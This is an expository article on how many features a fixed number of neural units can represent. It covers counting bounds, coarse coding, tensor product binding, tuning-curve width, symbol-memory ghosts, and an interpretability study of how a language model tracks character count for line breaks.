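# How many features fit in a fixed number of dimensions: coarse coding, tensor product binding and near-orthogonal superposition

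## Features, dimensions and what capacity counts

A layer of an artificial neural network is a group of units, each of which responds to the network's input with a number called its activity. A layer of d units turns each input into a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the encoders that turn text and images into vectors for search typically have at most 4,096 dimensions. Such a vector might have to represent far more objects, words, topics and relations than it has dimensions.

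Several schemes let d units represent more than d things. Geoffrey Hinton's coarse coding uses units that respond to broad, overlapping ranges. Paul Smolensky's tensor product binding multiplies the pattern for an item by the pattern for its role, so that the product records which item fills which role. Superposition gives each feature its own direction in the d-dimensional space, with the directions only nearly perpendicular. The calculated capacities of these schemes range from a few thousand to numbers with more than a thousand digits, depending on what one counts.

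Capacity here is a count of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input. The number might indicate whether a text is a question, or whether it is about dogs. It depends only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. A companion paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its active features include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Nearly all the other features a text could have are absent.

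### The local code

The most direct scheme gives each feature its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in their 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*. In *Sparse coding* (2008), Foldiak and Endres compare it to a keyboard without the Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character.

A local code gives each feature its own unit, so d units hold exactly d features. Any subset of the features can be present together, and each can be read from its unit without error from the others.

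If every combination of features is about equally likely, no code on binary (on/off) units does better than the local code, because there are 2^d combinations and the local code uses all 2^d patterns of activity. The local code wastes capacity when features are rare. Hinton and colleagues point out that a binary unit conveys one bit on average if it is on half the time, and much less if it is rarely on. If 20 of 4,096 features are present at a time, each unit is on about 0.5% of the time and conveys about 0.045 bits, so the whole layer carries about 180 of a possible 4,096 bits.

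### Why the question needs three numbers

In a dense code, the opposite extreme from a local code, each item switches on about half of the units. With 4,096 binary units, a dense code can represent 2^4096 items, a 1,234-digit number, but only one at a time. A table in Földiák (2002), *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, gives the number of items each code can represent at once as unlimited for a local code, several for a sparse code and one for a dense code. The question of how many features fit therefore involves two numbers, the size m of the feature set and the load k, which is the number of features present together. Peng and colleagues call these "dictionary size" and "description length".

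The number of units a layer needs depends on m, k and how the features may be recovered from its activity. Garg and colleagues define a linear readout as one weighted sum of the d activities for each feature, which must be within a tolerance ε of the feature's true value. If features are 0 or 1, any ε below one half is enough to tell present from absent. When the activity is a sum of feature directions and the readout is linear in this sense, d has to grow roughly as k² log m. If the readout can instead use any algorithm, d of order k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements.

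Capacity depends on the error allowed as much as on the method. Hinton and colleagues warn in a footnote that units must not have activity levels of arbitrary precision, since a single level could then represent an infinite amount of information. For example, if the i-th decimal digit of a unit's activity were 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, that one unit could represent every feature.

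One might hope that a ban on such digit-reading would rescue the question, but requiring a weighted sum and a threshold does not help. Bangachev and colleagues cite a theorem of Alon, Frankl and Rödl from 1985 that 2k + 1 dimensions let a linear threshold pick out any k of m items, however large m is. A short construction shows why. Number the items 1 to m. For a set S of k items, take the polynomial

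p(t) = ½ − the product of (t − s)² over all s in S,

and let its 2k + 1 coefficients be the activities of the units. To test for item i, weight those activities by 1, i, i², and so on up to i^(2k); the weighted sum is p(i). If i belongs to S, the product vanishes and the sum is ½. If it does not, the product is at least 1 and the sum is −½ or less. Five units can thus show any two out of a million items. The catch is that one of the five activities can reach about 10^24 and still has to be correct to within a fraction of a unit. When Bangachev and colleagues scale the vectors to length one, the margin they can guarantee in this case, meaning the distance between a correct answer and the threshold, is only about 4 × 10^−26.

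Real hardware stores each number in b bits, so a layer has at most 2^(db) states. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 128,256. They then repeatedly adjusted a single input vector until the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights frozen, reproduced a given text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct, and for up to 792 tokens when the text was a string of random words. Reading out the text took the whole network of eight billion parameters, run again for each token, so these results are weak evidence of how many features the next layer could pick up with one weighted sum each.

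### Thorpe's coloured shapes

A small example shows the trade-off between the numbers. In 1989 Thorpe drew up four codes for coloured shapes to illustrate the range between local and distributed codes in neuroscience. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as Hinton's chapter, presents them using neurons that are either on or off. There are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen possible objects.

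The local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. It can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle together with a blue square. A neuron in the next layer can also respond to any chosen group, for instance to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. Olah warns anyone who tests networks with linear readouts that such a readout would find "red" in this code by summing the neurons for all the red objects, although "red" is not one of the code's features in any useful sense.

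Thorpe's "semi-local" code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all. A green square activates two of them. The features here are the colours and shapes, and the code represents objects by combining them, which Olah calls composition.

In the "semi-distributed" code, a pair of active neurons represents each colour and each shape. For example, A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Four neurons form six pairs, so four neurons for colour and four for shape could represent six colours and six shapes, or twelve features in eight dimensions. A readout neuron for each colour fires only when both neurons in its pair are on. This works as long as only one colour is present at a time. Two colours that share no neuron turn on all four colour neurons, so all six colours appear to be present. Földiák calls such false readings "ghost" items.

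The dense code needs only four neurons, since four bits have sixteen states. A weighted sum with a threshold can still pick out any single object, because a plane can cut any one corner off a cube, and the same holds in four dimensions. But the green objects are now four corners in no particular arrangement, and in general no single weighted sum and threshold separates them from the other twelve. The code also cannot represent two objects at once.

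Olah argues that these codes mix two different strategies, composition and superposition, rather than differing only in how distributed they are. Both strategies draw on the same limited set of states. A layer of d binary neurons has 2^d states. If n features can combine freely, each of their 2^n combinations needs its own state, so n cannot exceed d. If the features never combine, each needs only one state, and 2^d of them fit, though retrieving them takes a non-linear step. People often credit distributed representations both with generalising to new combinations and with holding more features than neurons, but on Olah's argument, a code that does more of one can do less of the other. In practice composition is usually limited, because few features are active at once and many exclude one another. The combinations that never occur leave what Olah calls "holes", which superposition can use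 to represent more features.

### The counting bound

Simple counting turns Olah's argument into a formula. Suppose that exactly k of m features are present and that d binary units have to show which ones. The number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient C(m, k), and each set needs a pattern of its own, so

C(m, k) ≤ 2^d.

The left side is a product of k fractions, m/k, (m − 1)/(k − 1) and so on, and none of them is smaller than m/k. Hence (m/k)^k ≤ 2^d, and taking the k-th root gives

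m ≤ k · 2^(d/k).

A code can come close to this limit. C(m, k) is at most (em/k)^k, where e ≈ 2.718, so there are enough patterns to give every set a different one for up to about (k/e) · 2^(d/k) features. A reader with a complete lookup table could then decode the patterns without error. For 4,096 binary units, the exact condition C(m, k) ≤ 2^4096 allows the following.

| Features present at once (k) | d/k | Largest feature set (m) |
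|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | about 10^1233 |
| 20 | 204.8 | about 4 × 10^62 |
| 100 | 41.0 | about 8 × 10^13 |
| 500 | 8.2 | about 54,500 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | about 6,800 |

If any number of features may be present, m falls to 4,096 and no code can beat a local code. The gain over a local code is larger than any practical use would require at k = 20, but has almost disappeared at k = 1,000.

The same limit applies to group testing, which means finding k defective items among many by testing them in pools. *The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015) states that the number of possible defective sets must not exceed the 2^T outcomes of T yes-or-no tests, because each test yields at most one bit. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey, states the counting bound for any recovery algorithm. Requiring success on only most sets does not lower the limit much. With 2^d patterns a decoder can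 be right about at most 2^d sets, so a layer that is ten bits too small recovers at most one set in 1,024.

The counting bound doesn't account for how hard the readout is and applies only to binary units, but the ratio d/k in its exponent also appears when units take graded values. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a linear threshold can pick out any k of m items with the best possible margin, which is of order 1/√k, when d is of order k log(m/k), and that no smaller order of d is enough. Solving for m again gives k times an exponential in d/k. This differs from the k² of Garg and colleagues, who also consider threshold readouts, because Bangachev and colleagues can choose the vector for each set of items freely, whereas Garg and colleagues require it to be the sum of the directions of the set's members.

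### The binding problem

A code can also fail when it represents far fewer items than the counting bound allows. Hinton and colleagues encode the position of a dot in a plane with two groups of units. Each unit in the X group stands for an interval of the horizontal coordinate, and each unit in the Y group for an interval of the vertical one. A dot switches on one unit in each group, so with 2,048 units per group, 4,096 units distinguish about 4.2 million positions.

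Two dots at (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) turn on the same four units as dots at (x1, y2) and (x2, y1), so the activity doesn't distinguish the two scenes. This is the binding problem, in which the code shows which values are present but not which belong together. With k dots that share no coordinate, k! different scenes produce the same pattern. The units have enough states to distinguish every pair of dots, since 4.2 million positions give about 9 × 10^12 pairs and there are 2^4096 states, but the code gives many scenes the same state. It is a local code for coordinates and can represent any combination of those 4,096 features. It can also represent a dot at any of the millions of positions, but it can reliably represent only one dot at a time.

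A second form of the problem arises even with a single dot. Suppose a response unit should fire for (x1, y1) and (x2, y2), but not for (x1, y2) or (x2, y1). It adds up the weights from the active units and fires if the sum is above a threshold θ. The two wanted cases require the four weights to add up to more than 2θ, but the two unwanted cases require the same four weights to add up to at most 2θ, so no choice of weights works. For the same reason, the semi-local code for coloured shapes cannot drive a neuron that responds only to black circles and white triangles.

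Hinton and colleagues' first remedy is conjunctive encoding, which uses one unit for each combination of x and y. It removes both forms of the problem but needs many units. With 4,096 units, it covers a grid of only 64 by 64 zones, whereas the separate groups distinguished 2,048 values along each axis. The number of units needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. An edge segment in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to specify, so 4,096 units allow only four values of each. Coarse coding and tensor product binding both keep units that respond to combinations, but neither reserves a whole unit for each one.

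## Coarse coding of positions in a continuous space

When a grid with one unit per cell represents a single dot, only one of its 4,096 units is active. Coarse coding gives the units larger, overlapping zones, so each active unit narrows down the position less. But many units are active at once, and together they confine the dot to the small area inside all of their zones and outside the zones of the inactive units. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarsely tuned units can locate a feature more accurately than finely tuned ones.

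### Counting boundaries

The argument covers any feature that has a type, such as a dot or an edge, and p continuous parameters. These parameters make the feature a point in p-dimensional space. A dot in a plane has p = 2, and an edge segment in three-dimensional space has p = 6. Each of the d units is on only when the point lies in its zone. All zones are circles (balls, in higher dimensions) of the same radius r, with centres scattered uniformly at random.

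The accuracy of the code is the number of different activity patterns that appear as the point moves a standard distance. Suppose it moves in a straight line across a space of side 1. The pattern changes each time the line crosses the boundary of a zone. A line that enters a zone also leaves it, so the accuracy is twice the number of zones on the line's path. The line passes through a zone exactly when the zone's centre is within r of the line. In the plane, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r, which contains about 2rd of them, so the accuracy is about 4dr. In p dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder of radius r. Its cross-section has p − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to r^(p−1), and

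accuracy ∝ d · r^(p−1).

The count is slightly too high because a line can pass through the edge of a zone and leave it before crossing any other zone's boundary, which restores the earlier pattern. Hinton and colleagues consider this error negligible when every point lies in many zones.

In a grid with one unit per cell, accuracy is only the p-th root of d. In six dimensions, doubling the number of units therefore makes a grid about 12% more accurate, but it doubles the accuracy of a coarse code. Widening the zones helps the coarse code even more, since doubling r multiplies its accuracy by 2^5, or 32.

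The formula assumes that the zones cover the space, which requires large zones in six dimensions. With 4,096 units and r = 0.1, the zones cover only about 2% of a six-dimensional cube of side 1, and most features turn on no unit. A line crosses about 14 boundaries at r = 0.2 and about 440 at r = 0.4, while a grid allows four values per parameter. But a zone of radius 0.4 spans 80% of the range of every parameter.

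Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, explains the gain from coarse coding in terms of the boundaries of the units' zones. Distinguishing many small regions requires a large total boundary, and each unit contributes the boundary of its own zone. In p dimensions, a zone R times as wide has R^(p−1) times as much boundary, so the same total requires R^(p−1) times fewer units. For example, three overlapping arrays of square cells, each cell three times as wide as a fine one, can replace a fine grid in the plane. Each array needs a ninth as many units as the fine grid, so the three together need a third. In one dimension there is no saving, because an interval has two ends however long it is.

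### 4,096 units on a square

On a unit square with 4,096 units and r = 0.1, a line from one side to the other crosses about 4 × 4,096 × 0.1 ≈ 1,640 boundaries. A grid of 64 by 64 cells gives 64 different patterns along the same line. (These figures treat opposite sides of the square as joined, so that zones near an edge are not cut off.)

We can count the regions that the circles cut out with Euler's formula, which relates the corners, edges and faces of a figure drawn on a surface. Two circles cross at two points if their centres are less than 2r apart, which has probability 4πr², or about 12.6%, for random centres. The 4,096 circles form about 8.4 million pairs, so there are about 2.1 million crossing points. Four edge-ends meet at each crossing and every edge has two ends, so there are twice as many edges as crossings. On a square with joined sides, the formula then gives as many regions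 as crossings, about 2.1 million, compared with 4,096 for the grid. Scholes (2002) uses the same edge count to find the number of regions that great circles cut on a sphere, where there are two more regions than crossings.

Nearly every region has its own pattern of activity. A typical region is about 0.0007 wide, so its boundaries are almost straight, and any two regions cut out by straight lines have at least one of those lines between them.

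The separate X and Y groups distinguish twice as many positions as the coarse code, but the coarse code can represent several dots at once if they are far enough apart.

The number of regions grows as a power of d. MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* gives the most regions that n circles can make in a plane as n² − n + 2, which for 4,096 circles is about 16.8 million. For n hyperspheres in p dimensions, Weisstein, in *Space Division by Spheres*, gives the maximum as

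2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p)],

a polynomial of degree p in n. Doubling the units thus multiplies the maximum by about four in the plane and about 64 in six dimensions, while it would square the number of patterns in a dense code. For d = 4,096 and p = 6 the maximum is about 1.3 × 10^19, which is less than 2^64, out of 2^4096 possible states.

Most of those states never occur because each unit can respond only to a ball of neighbouring positions rather than an arbitrary set. At r = 0.1 each unit is on about 3% of the time and conveys about 0.2 bits, about sixty times as much as a unit in the grid. But the information from different units largely overlaps. Identifying one of 2.1 million regions takes only 21 bits, compared with 12 for the grid.

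### What the accuracy costs

When many dots crowd together, each zone contains several of them, and the active units no longer show where each dot is. This is the most important of several limits that Hinton and colleagues state. As a rule of thumb, the diameter of the zones should be of the same order as the spacing between dots that are present together. Units that count the dots in their zones, instead of just switching on, can tolerate a few close neighbours.

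Hinton's lecture distinguishes accuracy from resolution. Accuracy depends on how far one dot must move before the pattern changes, while resolution depends on how close two dots can be with the code still showing both. At r = 0.1, the pattern changes after an average movement of 0.0006, but two dots should be about 0.2 apart to be resolved. The table applies the rule of thumb to the square by placing the dots in a regular array, one zone diameter apart.

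| Code with 4,096 units | Units on for one dot | Patterns along a line | Regions (m) | Dots present together (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 64 by 64 | 1 | 64 | 4,096 | up to 4,096 |
| Coarse, r = 0.025 | 8 | 410 | 132,000 | 400 |
| Coarse, r = 0.05 | 32 | 819 | 527,000 | 100 |
| Coarse, r = 0.1 | 129 | 1,638 | 2.1 million | 25 |
| Coarse, r = 0.2 | 515 | 3,277 | 8.4 million | 6 |

In two dimensions, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy and divides the load by four. In six dimensions, it would divide the load by 64. If features are so dense that half the units of a grid would be on, coarse coding can only perform worse than the grid.

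Readout imposes another limit. If each active unit adds its own contribution to whatever the code drives, nearby points have similar effects. At r = 0.1, two dots 0.01 apart each turn on about 129 units and share all but about eight of them. A weighted sum that must respond to one dot and ignore the other has to rely on the few units they don't share. Hinton and colleagues therefore restrict coarse coding to tasks in which the right effect for a feature is roughly the average of the right effects for its neighbours. They think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it stops being true sets an upper limit on r. Converting the code back into finely tuned units would avoid the problem but would require the large number of units that coarse coding is meant to avoid.

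They also expect coarseness to grow whenever one coarse code drives another. They suggest that units may have to inhibit their neighbours to counteract this, but leave the question open.

### Broad or narrow tuning under noise

The units in this argument switch on or off exactly at their boundaries. Real neurons respond differently each time to the same stimulus, and their average response rises and falls smoothly around a preferred value. The graph of that average is the neuron's tuning curve, whose width σ corresponds to r. Analyses that include noise support broad tuning when features have three or more parameters or when readout time is short, but not in general.

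Many of these analyses use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible responses change when the stimulus changes slightly. Its inverse is a lower bound on the mean squared error of any unbiased estimate. Zhang and Sejnowski worked out in 1999 how it depends on tuning width. The number of neurons that respond to a stimulus is proportional to dσ^p. Each contributes in proportion to the square of its curve's slope, and so to 1/σ². Multiplying the two gives

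Fisher information ∝ d · σ^(p−2).

Narrow tuning is therefore better for one parameter, width makes no difference for two, and broad tuning is better for three or more. The Fisher information has an extra factor of 1/σ compared with Hinton's formula, because a wide curve has a gentle slope and noise blurs the point at which the response changes. Doubling the width in six dimensions multiplies the Fisher information by 16, which reduces the typical error by at most a factor of four, compared with 32 under Hinton's formula.

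*Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons* treats the width in each dimension separately and finds that neurons represent one parameter most accurately when their tuning is narrow along that parameter and broad along all the others. This fits the boundary argument, because the number of zones that a line crosses depends on how far the zones extend sideways from the line, not on their length along it.

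The rule for p depends on the assumptions. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, extended Zhang and Sejnowski's analysis to stimuli with a limited range. They found that narrow tuning is better for one or two parameters, and that for three or more there is a best width instead of a steady gain from broader tuning. The formula also holds each neuron's peak firing rate fixed, so broad tuning produces more spikes in total. If the total is fixed instead, only the factor 1/σ² remains and narrow tuning gives more Fisher information for any p. Harel and Meir (2019), in *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints*, conclude that there is no finite best width without a limit on the whole population's firing. According to Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, whether narrow or wide tuning is better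 depends on how the noise covaries between neurons, so there is no general answer.

Fisher information can mislead because it accounts only for small errors around the true value. *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited* (Berens, Ecker and colleagues, 2011) computed the error of an ideal decoder for 100 model neurons and decoding times from 10 to 1,000 milliseconds. Fisher information was highest with narrow tuning at every duration, but the ideal decoder did best with broad tuning when time was short and with narrow tuning when it was long. The widths that maximise Fisher information shrink as 1/d, so only three neurons respond to any stimulus, however many there are. Two very different stimuli then activate two separate groups of three, and the risk of mistaking one group for the other depends on the decoding time and does not fall as neurons are added. *MSE-based analysis of optimal tuning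 functions predicts phenomena observed in sensory neurons* (Yaeli and Meir, 2010) likewise found that the best width falls with decoding time and rises with noise and with prior uncertainty about the stimulus.

Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, calculated how much overlap minimises the mean squared error when a population encodes one parameter. They split the error into two parts. Small errors contribute an amount proportional to σ/d, which favours narrow tuning. Large errors occur when no neuron fires and the decoder has to guess, and the probability of this falls exponentially with dσ. The sum is smallest when σ is proportional to (log d)/d, and the mean squared error then falls as (log d)/d². Simulations with 64 to 2,048 neurons agreed with both results. Even in one dimension, then, the number of neurons responding to each stimulus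 should grow with the population, but only as the logarithm of d.

A unit could also have more boundary if it responded in several separate places. Grid cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, respond at regularly spaced locations. This periodic code has higher Fisher information than a code made of single-peaked neurons, but a decoder may mistake one of these locations for another. Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023), in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, simulated 600 neurons with two-parameter stimuli. Single-peaked neurons gave the smaller mean squared error for about the first 30 milliseconds. The periodic code then had the smaller error, but it still occasionally made errors that spanned the whole range. The extra time a periodic code needs grows with the number of parameters, which may be why neurons in early visual areas mostly have single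 peaks.

### A language model's position in a line of text

Place cells in the brain's hippocampus each fire when an animal is in a particular area, and the set of active cells indicates where it is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests that if artificial networks work the same way, many localised features should tile a continuous concept, instead of one feature tracking it along a single direction.

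In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a code in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, using prose with line widths from 15 to 150 characters. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the line width, and check whether the next word still fits.

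The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features that a separate learning method had extracted from the model's activity. Ten of these features rose and fell smoothly with the character count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened at higher counts, and two or three features were active at a time. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so the pattern is probably not specific to one dictionary.

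Ten on/off zones on a line have only twenty ends, so they could divide 150 counts into at most 21 intervals of about seven characters each. The model's features are graded, so the relative strengths of neighbouring features can indicate positions between them. An approximation built from the ten features alone closely followed the model's average activity across all 150 counts. Individual readings are noisier, and classifiers trained to identify the exact count from the activity after layer 1 had a root mean squared error of five characters.

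A character count has p = 1, where wide zones give no advantage, so Hinton's formula does not explain this code. Gurnee and colleagues explain it by the number of dimensions it uses. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts along a single direction would take only one, but the vectors for high counts would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise. The model instead places the counts along a curve that bends through a few dimensions, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the average activity. As a side effect, the cosine between the vectors for two counts falls below zero and then rises above it again as the counts get further apart.

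Two experiments indicate that the model uses this code. Removing the subspace that contains the curve strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the part of the activity that represents the count with its average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

Overlapping responses also help the model estimate how much room remains on the line. Several attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, compare the character count with the line width. One head gives nearly the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, an ambiguity that periodic tuning curves also have. The outputs of other heads vary most over different ranges, and the sum of all the outputs distinguishes all the values.

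The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Whether the word fits depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so a single weighted sum with a threshold can approximate the final decision without units for combinations of the two.

The character count's tuning became sharper over the first few layers, as later heads refined the estimates of earlier ones. Hinton and colleagues' worry that coarse codes grow coarser as they interact therefore does not apply to this count.

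T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same code in openly available models, using 1,000 documents with 150-character lines. A linear readout explained up to 87% of the variance in the count for Gemma-2-9B, 85% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Llama3.1-8B, but only 36% for GPT-2, which also predicts line breaks poorly. T-Tech also searched feature dictionaries from Gemma-2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and GPT-2. In each, the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features were spread over almost the whole line, though GPT-2's features were less cleanly tuned and peaked more often near the ends of the line.

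This replication is weaker evidence than the original because T-Tech did not alter the activity to see whether the predictions changed. A linear readout can also underestimate such a code. It explained only 49% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, although the Gemma-3 models that T-Tech tested predicted 64% to 75% of line breaks correctly. This is possibly because a linear readout measures how well the counts line up along one direction, but overlapping features can represent them accurately along a strongly curved path.

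## Coarse-coded memories for arbitrary symbols

Coarse coding of positions depends on geometry, because nearby points turn on similar sets of units. Many things a network must represent, such as names, have no such geometry. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, analysed a version of coarse coding for this case. Each of m symbols has a pattern, an arbitrary subset of the d binary units. Storing a symbol turns on all the units in its pattern, and units that are already on stay on. A symbol counts as present if every unit in its pattern is on. One weighted sum per symbol can check this, with a weight of 1 on each unit in the pattern and a threshold just below the pattern's size.

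In a position code, points with similar patterns lie close together, so confusing them is a small error. When the symbols are arbitrary, similar patterns don't indicate similar meanings, so a confusion can produce a completely unrelated symbol.

### Ghosts

Stored symbols can together turn on every unit of a symbol that was never stored. Rosenfeld and Touretzky, like Földiák, call such a symbol a ghost. The same thing can happen in Thorpe's semi-distributed code, where two colours could make all six appear present.

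Inspecting the memory does not, in general, show which symbols are ghosts, because storing a ghost would turn on no new units. But if every symbol that appears present has at least one unit that none of the others share, none of them is a ghost.

The capacity k is the largest number of symbols that the memory can store before the probability of at least one ghost exceeds a chosen limit, P. This limit applies to the whole symbol set, so the probability that a given symbol is a ghost is about P/m. If P is zero, the memory can store any k symbols without a ghost. A local code is the special case in which m, k and d are equal and P is zero.

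### Random receptors

The easiest scheme to analyse is what Rosenfeld and Touretzky call random receptors. Each unit belongs to each symbol's pattern with probability s, independently of everything else.

After k symbols have gone into the memory, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. A unit prevents an unstored symbol from becoming a ghost if it belongs to that symbol's pattern and is off, which has probability s(1 − s)^k. The symbol becomes a ghost only if none of the d units does this. There are nearly m unstored symbols, so when P is small,

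P ≈ m · [1 − s(1 − s)^k]^d.

A larger s gives each symbol more units, which makes it harder to cover, but it also makes each stored symbol turn on more units. The best value maximises s(1 − s)^k. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − s = ks, so

s = 1/(k + 1).

For large k, the maximum is close to 1/(ek), and the bracket raised to the power d is close to exp(−d/(ek)). Solving for m gives

m ≈ P · exp(d/(ek)) ≈ P · exp(0.368 d/k).

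With 4,096 units and k = 50, each symbol has about 80 units, and 50 stored symbols turn on about 63% of the layer. If the ghost probability may reach 1%, the symbol set can contain about 10^11 symbols. Doubling k to 100 reduces that to about 33,000 (35,000 by the approximate formula), which is about three million times smaller.

The ratio d/k matters much more than the ghost probability. Making ghosts ten times rarer requires either a symbol set one tenth the size or about 6.3 more units for each stored symbol, which is about 630 more units at k = 100.

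### Four schemes

Rosenfeld and Touretzky compared random receptors with three other schemes.

| Scheme | Symbols (m) | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded overlap | at most exp(0.367 d/k) | none |
| Random fixed-size patterns | 0.0086 · exp(0.468 d/k) at P = 1%; 0.0008 · exp(0.473 d/k) at P = 0.1% | rare |
| Random receptors | P · exp(0.368 d/k) | rare |
| Partitioned binary coding | exp(0.347 d/k) | none |

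With bounded overlap, every pattern has the same size L, and no two patterns share more than (L − 1)/k units. Any k stored symbols therefore cover at most L − 1 units of another symbol's pattern, leaving at least one unit off, so that symbol can't appear as a ghost. The formula gives only an upper limit, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky estimated numerically for memories with fewer than 1,000 units and loads below 50.

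Partitioned binary coding divides the units into k slots that each hold one symbol. Half the units in a slot hold a binary code and the other half hold its complement, so no code can cover another. Rosenfeld and Touretzky include it as a reference point but do not consider it properly distributed, because a symbol's pattern depends on its slot.

Random fixed-size patterns do better than random receptors because they avoid unusually small patterns, which easily become ghosts, and unusually large ones, which create ghosts. The formulas in the table are fits to calculations for 70 to 1,000 units. Memories that Rosenfeld and Touretzky built this way had about the capacity they had calculated.

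They expected the two random schemes to become equivalent in very large memories, but the difference in the exponent persists. When half the units are on, a symbol with L units is a ghost with probability of about 2^−L. Storing k symbols turns on half the units if L is about 0.693 d/k, so the exponent is 0.693² d/k, or 0.480 d/k. With 4,096 units and k = 100, 28 units per symbol allow roughly 3.5 million symbols at P = 1%, about a hundred times as many as random receptors. Although fluctuations in pattern size shrink relative to the average as patterns grow, they still matter because the ghost probability depends exponentially on pattern size.

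In a memory of a few thousand units, overlaps between random patterns also vary a good deal. To even out the overlaps, Rosenfeld and Touretzky start with patterns of equal size and repeatedly swap two symbols between the receptive fields of two units. They keep a swap only if it doesn't make the overlaps less even.

### Distance from the counting bound

The counting bound allows m to grow as exp(0.693 d/k), apart from a factor of order k. The exponent for random receptors is 53% of that. At k = 100, the bound allows about 8 × 10^13 symbols, compared with 33,000 for random receptors.

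Part of the loss comes from the readout. In group testing terms, a symbol is an item, a unit's receptive field is a pool, and an active unit is a positive test. The survey *Group Testing* analyses a decoder that rules out every item in a negative test and declares all the others defective, which is the readout used here. With random pools, the decoder needs about ek ln m tests, which is the random-receptors formula in another form. With even slightly fewer tests, its probability of error approaches one as the problem grows.

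Better decoders also use the active units. One of them discards every symbol that has an inactive unit, then accepts a remaining symbol only if it has an active unit that belongs to no other remaining symbol. This decoder uses Rosenfeld and Touretzky's test for the absence of ghosts to remove them. It needs about ek ln(m/k) or ek ln k units, whichever is larger. According to *Group Testing*, the best decoders approach the counting bound when patterns have nearly equal sizes and k grows no faster than about m^0.409. These decoders have to evaluate the symbols jointly, whereas the simple readout needs only one weighted sum and a threshold for each symbol.

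### One memory or two

Dividing a memory into two halves wastes units if nothing is known about which symbols it will store. If a designer splits the symbol set in half at random and gives each group its own units, one group will sometimes contain many more than half of the stored symbols, so both sets of units need spare capacity. For 2,000 symbols and a ghost probability of 0.1%, Rosenfeld and Touretzky calculated that an undivided memory needs 25% to 50% fewer units.

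Their calculation covered small loads. Larger loads divide more evenly, so the saving shrinks. For the memory with 4,096 units, k = 100 and 33,000 symbols, it is only about 6%.

Knowing the demand in advance can reverse the result. If there are two separate symbol sets and no more than k symbols from either must be stored at once, two memories need fewer units than one. A merged memory needs about 3.8k extra units because it has to hold any 2k symbols from the combined set, even when most come from one set.

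### The working memory of a production system

In *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, Touretzky and Hinton (1988) built a network that applied if-then rules to a working memory of facts. Each fact was a triple of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, such as (F A B), so there were 15,625 possible facts. A local code would have needed one unit for each possible fact, but the working memory had only 2,000 units.

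Each unit had three random sets of six letters, one for each position in a triple, and responded to the 216 triples whose letters were all in the matching sets. On average, a triple turned on about 28 units. Building the units this way let another part of the network break triples into their letters. Smolensky later showed that the memory is a slice of a tensor product.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky measured the memory's capacity by storing random triples until the first ghost appeared, and repeated this 10,000 times. At a ghost probability of 1%, the memory held 48 triples. The random-receptors formula predicts 51, so they concluded that the structure of the receptive fields reduced capacity only slightly.

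That comparison probably understates how much structure reduced capacity. Touretzky and Hinton had adjusted the receptive fields to make the patterns nearly equal in size, and most triples had 26 to 29 units. The formula for fixed-size patterns is therefore a better comparison, and it predicts about 65 triples. It was fitted to smaller memories, but a direct calculation for 2,000 units with 28 per triple also gives about 65. By this measure, structure reduced capacity by about a quarter.

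Structure also made capacity depend on which triples were stored. Two triples that differed in one letter shared about six units on average, while two with no letter in common in the same place shared about 0.25. Touretzky and Hinton looked for the unstored triple with the largest fraction of its units active. That fraction averaged 60% after ten random triples were stored, and 100% after ten triples of the form (F A x), with x a different letter each time. In the second case, the active units no longer showed which triples beginning with F A were stored, although they still showed that an unrelated triple was absent.

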